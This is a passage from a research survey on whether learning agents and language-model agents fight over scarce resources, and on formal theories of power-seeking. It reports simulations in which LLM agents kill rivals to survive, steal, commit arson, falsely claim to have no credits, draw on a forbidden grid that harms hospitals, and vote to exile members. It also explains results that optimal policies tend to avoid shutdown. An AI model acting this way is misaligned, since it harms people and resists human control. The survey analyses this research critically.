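With inequity aversion, the low-paid agents fell behind so quickly that they stopped moving altogether. The high-paid agents then had the apples to themselves.

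The researchers also tried social value orientation. This method compares an agent's recent total reward with the average of the others, expresses the ratio as an angle, and penalises any distance from 45 degrees, the angle for equal totals. Suppose two agents behave in the same way, but one is rewarded less and has a total of 2 while the other has 6. The less-rewarded agent's angle is about 72 degrees. It can bring the angle closer to 45 by tagging the other agent, which stops that agent from collecting rewards.

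The trained agents did roughly this. Both types hit others equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of play, so the low-paid agents were evidently aiming at them. The number of hits alone would not have shown this, but Demir and colleagues also calculated the peace score separately for each type.

Their solution is to compare each agent with its own record:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

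The minimum and maximum are the agent's lowest and highest recent totals so far. If the low-paid agent's total has ranged from 0 to 2.5 and the high-paid agent's from 0 to 7.5, both now score 0.8, so neither has a reason to tag the other for the sake of equality. The gap in peace between the two types disappeared with this correction and two other changes to the method.

A second version of the game rewarded all agents equally but gave five of them a wider beam. The corrected methods again reduced the differences between the types. For this version, Demir and colleagues also hand-set a separate weight on the fairness penalty for each type, so the result depends partly on the designer knowing which type has the advantage.

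### Payments and contracts

Agents can also transfer reward to each other. Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, in which an agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected sends the value of its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that value from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the same amount from its own reward.

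In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose a defector gets 0 and reports it to a cooperator that has averaged −3. The difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Two cooperators have no difference to exchange and keep −1 each, so defecting on a cooperator is now worse than cooperating. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number would not change this, because the amounts exchanged scale with the payoffs. DRIVE agents cooperated under both the original and the rescaled payoffs.

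As Demir and colleagues summarise *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), agents exchange reward according to whether a predefined contract classes their actions as cooperative or defective.

In the Gathering example, a contract might require the attacker to give the victim 4 apples for every tag. An attack that gained 3 apples would then lose 1, and the victim would recover 4 of the 5 apples it lost. Both agents would have a reason to sign, since each collects 200 apples if neither attacks and only 143 if they keep shooting at each other.

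The same contract could do harm in the commons game, where tagging kept the group from eating all the apples. A contract there would have to penalize agents for taking the last apples in a patch, and it would need someone who can see who took them and transfer the reward.

### When the beam enforces a norm

An agent that tags a rival to stop it from taking the last apple may be robbing the rival, if it then eats the apple itself, or protecting the stock, if it leaves the apple so that more can grow. Counting tags does not distinguish between the two.

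Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn which behavior their group punishes. Earlier work by Köster and colleagues had used a hand-written classification of approved and disapproved behavior. In the new system, every agent sees a public record of occasions on which one agent could have zapped another, what the potential shooter saw, and whether it fired. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to estimate the probability $p$ that the group would disapprove. It then receives an extra internal reward:

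$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +a & \text{if it zaps when } p \geq 0.5 \\ -b & \text{if it zaps when } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

In most of the experiments, $b$ was twice $a$, so an unpopular zap cost more than a popular one earned.

The agents played two games adapted from Melting Pot. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries of a given colour grow faster when more of the field is that colour, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. In a version of Clean Up, agents must concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution. Agents in both games take on the colour of their latest work and turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to spot.

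Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up, groups with the norm-learning system coordinated better and earned more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting losses from being zapped. Total zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement came from a change in how agents used the zapping beam.

Vinitsky and colleagues measured that change by comparing how likely agents of each colour were to get zapped. In Allelopathic Harvest, the learned norm put more pressure on agents that ate without planting or planted the wrong colour. The same approach would work in the commons game, where researchers could record whether a target was about to eat in a sparse patch and what the shooter did with the apple afterwards.

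The system can also reinforce bad habits, because it copies whatever the group already punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early pattern of punishment may simply be to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry, in which case the system would make attacks over berries the norm. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, although half the agents preferred red and the other half preferred green.

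Agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves still earned more than the baseline, though less than agents with the full public record. The researchers had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps, because when it kept learning, returns rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once everyone stops a forbidden behavior, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden.

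### Changing how the agents learn

Opponent-shaping methods take account of the other agent's next update, which an independent learner ignores. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns, the first agent adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

which is its return after the other agent has taken a learning step of size $\eta$. An agent of this kind could find the better choice in the Up and Down game of Shoham and colleagues, where playing Up teaches the other player to move Right.

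It is hard to predict how opponent shaping would affect tagging. An agent might refrain from shooting so that its rival learns that peace brings more reward, or it might shoot more so that its rival learns to stay away. Altmann and colleagues point out that opponent-shaping methods need access to the opponents' parameters.

Another approach is to steer all the agents towards a better equilibrium. In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) aim for a correlated equilibrium, in which agents can coordinate their actions, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no agent gains by departing from its part. They measure the incentive to depart by regret, which is how much more an agent would have received by choosing action $a'$ while the others acted as before.

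$$\text{regret}_i(a') = \max\big(Q_i(s,a',a_{-i}) - Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\,0\big)$$

During training, a central network uses information from all the agents to estimate these regrets. The method then maximises the agents' total return while trying to keep each agent's regret below a limit.

Lee and colleagues compared it with two established methods in Melting Pot's Harvest, with five runs each.

| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Total reward × (1 − Gini) |
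|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134 | 0.26 | 99 |
| MAPPO | 117 | 0.18 | 95 |
| QMIX | 94 | 0.40 | 59 |

The new method earned 15% more than MAPPO but shared the reward less equally. Its lead on the combined score was about 4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of MAPPO's results between runs (7.6). The comparison includes no measure of tagging, so the extra reward could have come from less fighting, better harvesting or both.

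It is also unclear how much the regret limit contributed in Harvest. The method trains agents to maximise the group's reward, which would favour a larger harvest even without the limit. When the researchers removed the limit in a simpler chasing game, the average reward fell only from 12.6 to 10.9, with a standard deviation of about 7 in both cases. They also measured stability in Harvest with the network's own regret estimates, so an error in those estimates could make an unstable arrangement look stable.

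*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, the study whose PPO agents never recovered from overharvesting, goes further and replaces the agents' rewards altogether. A program ranks whole episodes by a social measure such as efficiency or peace. A shared network then learns to assign rewards to individual steps so that their sum is higher in the better episode. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the sums for two episodes, the network's probability that $x$ is better is

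$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

For example, sums of 12 and 10 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match the rankings. The agents learn from the network's predicted rewards instead of from apples.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* reports that PPO agents escaped the collapse with this method. In one of its two variants, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, although nobody had programmed that rule. When the researchers ranked episodes by efficiency and peace together, peace improved without reducing efficiency. This is direct evidence that a designer can reduce tagging by changing the reward. But the agents no longer gain anything from apples as such, so the experiment removes the original conflict of interest and doesn't show how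 agents who still had that conflict could coexist.

### Agents with different owners

Most of these methods assume that one designer controls the whole group, or at least can see everyone's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues explain why this may not hold. A company may want to keep its agents' reward function secret, privacy rules may forbid sharing it, and people who share a system with the agents can't publish their rewards from moment to moment. Punishments are easier to observe than rewards. For example, anyone nearby can hear a driver honk.

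| Method | What the experiment showed about tagging | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | only the reward lost to fines | every agent's recent rewards |
| Fairness relative to an agent's own record | hits and time out of play, by type of agent | reports from visible agents, which also pass on what they know about others |
| Learned norms | total zaps and who received them | a public record of zaps, or a less effective private one |
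| Phi-Actor-Critic | nothing | a central network that sees all agents during training |
| Reward prediction | time out of play | control over every agent's reward |

Access to information isn't enough if it can be false. Under DRIVE, for example, a defector that doesn't report its reward could avoid giving up part of it. DRIVE works when the designer programs every agent to follow the protocol, but an owner who benefits from cheating might change their agent's program.

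One owner acting alone has fewer options. The result with a single inequity-averse agent in Harvest is encouraging because the other four agents were ordinary selfish learners. But that agent's owner would lose reward by issuing fines, while everyone benefited from the apples. Giving only one agent an aversion to being ahead is even less attractive, since selfish agents can exploit it, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge.

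*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a trust value between −1 and 1, based only on what that agent can observe. The value rises after good outcomes, such as finding plenty of food nearby, and falls after harmful ones. It affects how much the agent experiments and how far it relies on actions that have worked before.

Chen and colleagues tested agents with and without trust in a grid game where resources recover after harvesting. Across 30 runs, agents with trust clashed less over the same squares and left more resources than agents without it. They measured clashes over resources, not tagging. All the agents in a run used the same method, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent with trust would fare among aggressive ones.

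### Does learned cooperation last?

Further training may undo the cooperation a method produces. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) kept training agents that already cooperated. They counted cooperation as lost when a group failed five checks in a row.

The agents played two small two-player games. MinEx is about producing and exchanging goods, and CleanUp-lite is a reduced version of the river game. The researchers multiplied all training rewards by a constant, which does not change which strategies are best. They also varied how the agents learned to estimate future reward. In many actor-critic agents, the part of the network that chooses actions shares layers with the part that estimates future reward, so improving the estimates can change behavior by accident.

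These are the numbers of MinEx runs, out of 60, in which agents lost cooperation:

| Rewards multiplied by | Return estimates can change the shared layers | Return estimates cannot change them | No learned return estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

Half the groups with fully shared layers stopped cooperating with the original rewards, and all of them stopped when the rewards were four times as large, even though the incentives were the same.

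Separating the two parts of the network does not always help. In CleanUp-lite, all 300 runs with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's updates, lost cooperation, including those without learned return estimates. With plain gradient descent, CleanUp-lite runs lost cooperation only when layers were shared and rewards were multiplied by 4, and then in 11 of 20 runs. The MinEx runs in the table also used Adam. With plain gradient descent, no MinEx group lost cooperation.

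Agents in CleanUp-lite can zap each other, and an agent that is hit freezes for five steps. But Hao and colleagues judged cooperation by reward, apples and pollution, so a group that began zapping more would still have counted as cooperative as long as it kept the river clean and kept getting apples.

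## Do language model agents also fight over scarce resources?

Language model agents do fight over scarce resources in some simulations, but for a different reason than reinforcement learners. Agents in the Gathering game learned to shoot because, over thousands of episodes, shooting brought them more apples. Most language model agents do not learn during the simulation. A company has already trained the model, largely on human writing, and the model's weights stay fixed during the experiment. At each step the model receives a prompt describing the rules and the current situation, and it outputs an action. The prompt may include a record of earlier steps, so the agent can respond to what has happened. But an attack that gains resources does not change the model, so any tendency to attack has to come from the earlier training and the prompt.

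A high beam rate in Gathering usually indicates that firing increases an agent's reward. The same inference is unsafe for a language model agent, because it may attack when it has little to gain or hold back when attacking would help. Interpreting its attacks requires knowing what the prompt told it and what it could have gained by attacking.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30 × 30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step when it stays still and 2 when it moves. A food source gives 50 units, and reproducing uses 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can send messages, give energy away or attack, which kills the target and gives its energy to the attacker. The prompt contains no goal, not even survival, but it includes the option to "attack and kill" others to get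 their energy.

In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked occasionally, while the other models did not. For a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other one immediately. They then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt and repeated the test.

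| Model | Trials with an attack, original prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. The figures for sharing also fit six trials. With the "game" prompt, for example, GPT-4o gave energy away an average of 0.5 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Six trials would produce those numbers if GPT-4o gave energy away three times in one trial and never in the other five. So GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials, and then in one of six.

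With six trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true attack rate runs from 36% to almost 100% for GPT-4o, and from 0% to 46% for a model that never attacked. If the extra sentence made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GPT-4o and a model that never attacked is somewhat stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.5% of the time.

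The test also has only one level of food. It shows that some models attack when there is nothing to eat, but it can't show that the lack of food was the cause without an otherwise identical version that has food. What the agents wrote suggests that it was. One told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." All the experiments used the same basic prompt, which mentions energy sources on the grid, so an agent could reasonably hope to find food if it survived longer.

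Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. A single instinct looks unlikely given another of their experiments, in which they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned them that stepping on the poison would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, crossed the poison every time. GPT-4.1 mini, which had never attacked, crossed it in only a third of trials. If a general drive to stay alive caused the attacks, the models that attacked should also have been the ones that avoided the poison. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini do not. The results also don't support the paper's statement that larger models are more aggressive, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

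The wording of the attack option seems to matter less than the "game" sentence. Masumori and Ikegami report similar behavior when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". All three versions still included the benefit of attacking, which a Gathering agent has to discover for itself. In some games elimination is itself a goal, such as the one in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), where a player can win by eliminating everyone else. An attack there may simply be an attempt to win.

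### Ten agents in a town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports a much richer simulation, run at the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in a town for 15 days, each with a role such as scientist or conflict mediator. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it reached zero. Every few days they could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved the credits. They could also steal credits, punch each other and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth ran on a mixture of models. The crime totals below come from the company's announcement of the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

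| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" and published one representative run. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but the general pattern stayed the same. It doesn't give the numbers from the other runs. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

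Crimes were defined as successful punches, thefts or arsons, but the counts are inconsistent. For the mixed town, the paper's per-agent breakdown lists 237 violations, while the announcement reports 352 crimes. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to one agent in a table but 56 in the text. At least one of the 237 violations was a threat, which the definition excludes. These discrepancies are too small to explain the differences between the towns, but they make the exact totals unreliable.

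Most of the crime was not competition for resources either. Only 24 of the 237 listed violations in the mixed town were thefts, the only crime that earns credits. Another 55 were arsons, which earn the arsonist nothing, and nearly all the rest were presumably punches. Agents had a separate reason to punch, because the prompt listed punching among the ways to refill a need called "Influence", though it also noted that violence is criminal. The prompt also instructed the conflict mediator to use physical confrontations and the resource strategist to destabilize rivals. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

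Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a town vote, so a punch could not kill, and violence did not decide who survived. Everyone survived in the Gemini town, which had the most crime. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crime but died because they failed to do what was needed to stay alive.

The prompts were the same in every town, yet the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed hundreds, so the model clearly mattered. However, the Claude agents also competed for credits, by falsely pleading that they had none left. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, more than in any other town.

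An agent's neighbors may also affect its behavior. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, which threatened and twice robbed a Gemini agent that had burned its home. Grok agents committed violations in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, filling three of the ten roles, so their roles may partly explain the lower rate. Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed only three, though its role as conflict mediator may help explain its low count.

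The towns differed in their models and not in their supply of credits, so the comparison can't show whether scarcity causes violence.

### When researchers change the supply

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *SURVIVAL AT ANY COST?*, varied the supply of power. Four copies of the same model had to keep their power above zero for 13 turns, which took 12.5 units each. In the scarce version, each agent started with 10 units and a shared battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each drew exactly 2.5. In the ample version, each started with 30 and needed nothing more. Agents could also take 10 units at a time from a forbidden power grid, but the prompt included a warning that this would harm people in hospitals and homes.

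They ran 11 models ten times in each version. These are the average numbers of times per run that the four agents together used the forbidden grid:

| Model | Ample supply | Scarce supply | Agents surviving under scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

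Scarcity made the heaviest users of the grid use it more, but they already used it 20 to 27 times per run when they had more than twice the power they needed. Scarcity significantly changed behavior in five of the 11 models. Behavior varied much more with the choice of model than with the supply of power.

The prompt contributed here as well. Unlike Masumori and Ikegami, Mohammadi and Yavari told agents that their primary goal was to survive. When they added a short passage saying that agents feel guilt after using the grid and satisfaction after sharing power, Gemini's grid use under scarcity fell from 36.0 to 8.5 and Qwen's from 31.3 to 20.8. Agents in this game could not attack each other, and the grid never ran out. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model will harm outsiders to get a resource, which may not predict how it treats a rival.

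In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), thinking uses up the agents' energy. The agents are five small open models that lose energy for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they write, and larger models lose more per token. They earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions, called jobs. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. They are prompted to maximize either their own energy or the group's.

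Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. When agents worked for themselves, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. Of the two larger models, Qwen3-8B went from lasting 14.0 rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B went from 5.2 to 7.2. Neither change is reliable, because there were only five runs and they varied widely. Agents chose the same job more often, 17.2 times per run instead of 12.8, as expected with fewer jobs to choose from.

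In a separate version, an agent could spend 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B ever did this, four times in all, and only when agents were working for themselves. This is weak evidence about how agents would behave under scarcity, because Hansen and colleagues kept 12 jobs per round in this version. With that many jobs, the five agents had little to gain by driving each other out. Sabotage also earned the saboteur nothing and used up its action for the round. Even a purely selfish agent would rarely have used it, just as Gathering agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

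The stated goal had a clearer effect on donations. In the basic version with 12 jobs, agents told to maximize their own energy never gave any away. When told to maximize the group's energy, one of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to revive the larger models, and sometimes ran out of energy itself.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reduced competition to a single choice: try to use a shared resource, or hold back. Seven agents shared a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. If too many tried, the system overloaded and those that had held back scored a point. Otherwise, those that had used it scored. The agents ran on very small, old models such as GPT-2, which predicted demand from recent rounds. If a model put the probability of there being enough room at $q$, its agent tried to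 use the resource with probability

$$p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)$$

where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the agent follows its model. If $q$ is 0.3, an agent with $p = 0.9$ tries 34% of the time, and one with $p = 0.1$, which mostly does the opposite of what its model suggests, tries 66% of the time. In some versions $p$ changed with experience, so these agents did learn during the simulation, although the language models themselves stayed fixed.

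When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, mixing different models and letting agents learn increased overload. Letting agents form groups with similar values of $p$ reduced it again. When it could serve more than half, all three effects reversed.

The comparison reflects less badly on sophisticated agents than the title suggests. The simplest population did best under scarcity partly because Johnson had already worked out how often each agent should try, based on the capacity. With room for two of the seven agents, each tried at random two sevenths of the time, which by calculation overloads the system in about 32% of rounds.

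Overload is not a kind of fighting either, since no agent could block or remove another. Johnson compares the groups to the tribes in *Lord of the Flies* and reports that, with room for only one agent, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds and agents that followed their model's predictions won 84% of rounds. But only agents that held back can win an overloaded round, so at least about nine tenths of those wins came from staying away from the resource.

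### Newer models and the power to exile

Newer models have replaced all those used in the two-agent test and in Mohammadi and Yavari's study. The models in Emergence World are more recent but also out of date, and Akkil and colleagues chose them over each company's best to save money. The newest models in this line of work, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, played the orchard game OpenHarvest, in which researchers measured harvesting but not attacks.

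*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) partly updates earlier findings by testing eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5. The experiment extends GovSim, a simulated fishery in which most groups of language models fail to preserve the stock (*Draining the Energy Commons*, 2026). Five agents each need 7 units of fish per round for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the lake doubles, up to the lake's capacity. They can also write laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote, including laws that exile a member.

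In the scarcest version, the capacity falls to 56, so the lake can supply 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents. Removing one member would solve the shortage, so the group has a much stronger reason to remove someone than agents had to commit sabotage in the Energy Society.

The agents often proposed exile but almost never approved it. Voters saw a preview of each proposal, and in 16.9% of the 2,171 proposals across all levels of supply, the preview named an agent who would be removed. Only 1.6% of those proposals passed. In the scarcest version, only one group in 40 completed the 12 rounds without anyone starving. Tagging in the 2017 commons game removed enough harvesters to let the apples recover, but these agents mostly refused to remove anyone, even by law. Their refusals only partly explain the starvation, because when Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every exile law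 passed and only 15% of groups avoided starvation.

Approval depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm varied when one law's removal clause would take effect. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when it would remove someone immediately and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most could describe the removal in their own words. In another test, Rehm added short notes to a ballot on the voter's own exile, and approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note. A single sentence in the prompt mattered most when fish were scarce. The five notes that Rehm compared across levels of supply produced results within 9 percentage points of each other when fish were plentiful, but under the worst scarcity the spread was almost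 90 points.

Rehm also gave some groups in the scarcest version a treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute only by passing a law. Proposals to exile members almost disappeared, and 27.5% of groups avoided starvation, most of them with all five members still present. This is better evidence than the two-agent test that scarcity leads language models to consider excluding others, because Rehm compared groups with and without the extra resources in the same fishery.

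Allowing the models to reason at length before proposing and voting had the opposite effect, making them propose and approve exile more often. Again, 27.5% of groups avoided starvation, but all of them did so by reducing their membership. Exile still required a majority, so the experiment can't show how often a single agent would have removed a rival if it could have acted alone.

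## What does the theory of power predict when agents share a world?

An agent in Gathering learns to shoot because removing its rival leaves it more apples. Some researchers expect a broader pattern, called instrumental convergence, in which capable agents with very different goals all tend to seek resources and control because these help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this informally, and later researchers tried to prove versions of it, first for a single agent and then for several agents sharing a world.

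### POWER for a single agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals. A goal here is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return the agent could get from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average reward per step, so POWER stays on the same scale as the rewards.

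Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a final state gets that state's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With $n$ such states to choose from, POWER is $n/(n+1)$. The second option adds about 0.17 to POWER, while the tenth adds less than 0.01.

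These values depend on the distribution from which the rewards are drawn. To make a claim about "most" goals without choosing one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action "tends to be optimal" if it is optimal under at least as many of these shuffled versions as the alternative is.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which is a single final state, or carry on and settle in any of three other states. If it cares only about the long run, it goes to the state with the highest reward. Shuffling the rewards among the four states puts the highest one on "off" in a quarter of the shuffles, so the agent carries on in the other three quarters.

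The general theorem requires that, after some states are relabelled, every future available after one action matches a future available after the other. The action with the larger set of futures then tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when it is a final state and the agent could settle in several other states instead. In their Pac-Man example, the rules stay the same but the rewards vary. Dying at once leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final situations within reach.

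An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for more goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals. These numbers can arise when a short path leads to a choice of two rooms, a longer path leads to a choice of those two and one more, and only the rooms carry reward. The longer path offers more POWER, but it is worth taking only if the extra room is the best of the three, which is true for a third of goals.

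None of these results involves a second agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### The best response to everyone else

The formula does not carry over directly to a shared world because, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes, a Markov game has no single optimal policy. The value $V^*_R$ is undefined until we specify how the other agents act.

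Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, written with Turner as mentor, fixes the strategies of all the other players and asks how well the remaining one could do against them. The game lasts one round. Each player $i$ draws a goal $t_i$ at random, then chooses an action. If $\sigma$ is the full set of strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ is everyone's except player $i$'s, then

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a} f_i(t_i, a, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

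where $f_i$ is the expected reward from action $a$. POWER is now an average best response. It measures what a player could get, which may be more than its own strategy actually earns.

Stavrianos's theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least $c$, and the total equals $c$ exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

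The proof is short. For any goal, a player's best action earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy, which may be a mixture of better and worse actions. Averaging over goals and adding up the players gives

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \;\geq\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\sum_a \sigma_i(a \mid t_i)\, f_i(t_i,a,\sigma_{-i})\Big] = c$$

The middle expression is the players' total expected reward, which is $c$ by definition. The two sides are equal only if every player is making a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

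Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so $c$ is 0.

| Matcher's strategy | Other player's strategy | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always heads | always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| always heads | even mix | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| heads 70% of the time | even mix | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
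| even mix | even mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the other player could win every round by showing tails, while the matcher can only break even against an even mix. As the matcher moves towards an even mix, its POWER stays at 0 and the other player's falls. Playing better removes mistakes that the others could have exploited, but it does not raise a player's own POWER, which depends only on what the others do.

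Littman's soccer policy, an example with learning agents, never beat the challenger trained against it. While the policy stayed fixed, its opponent had a great deal of POWER, although its earlier opponents had not used that POWER.

### What this implies about fighting over resources

Stavrianos draws a general principle from the theorem and calls it power-scarcity: in games with several agents, one agent's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. As agents get better at taking their opportunities, less POWER is left unclaimed. This would be consistent with agents starting to fight over resources only once they are advanced enough.

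The theorem supports only part of that picture. It applies to constant-sum games, where whatever one player wins the others must lose, so it already assumes conflict. The food games are not constant-sum, because fighting changes how much the agents collect in total.

The theorem also covers only a single round, with no resource to seize now and use later. In a two-player constant-sum game with fixed goals, each player gets the same reward in every equilibrium. Once both play well, their POWER sums to $c$, but neither can take any from the other. To represent a fight over resources, the theory must include an earlier move that changes the game the players face next, as tagging a rival does. Stavrianos planned an extension to games with many steps.

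Outside constant-sum games, power-scarcity is a conjecture. At the opposite extreme, where all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that the total POWER equals the sum of what each player could get in the best case. This can't be true of every equilibrium, because players with shared goals can still coordinate badly. Suppose two players each get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although the best case is 2.

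One reader objected that the theorem was "pretty obvious", because when someone plays a zero-sum game better, the other players have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him. He had first tried defining power as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but abandoned that definition. When Stavrianos proposed the theorem, Turner did not believe it, because he expected the players' POWER to sum to a constant whatever strategies they used. He was also pleased to have proved a common intuition using the same concept of POWER as in the single-agent results. The reader became somewhat more enthusiastic after seeing that POWER measures how well a player could do if the others kept their strategies fixed.

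Turner's first expectation fails in the top row of the matching pennies table, where the sum is 2. Another reader found it troubling that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly. The group is no better off in that row, because the matcher wins 1 every round and the other player loses 1. Total POWER is therefore a poor measure of how well a group is doing, but its excess over $c$ measures how exploitable the players' strategies are.

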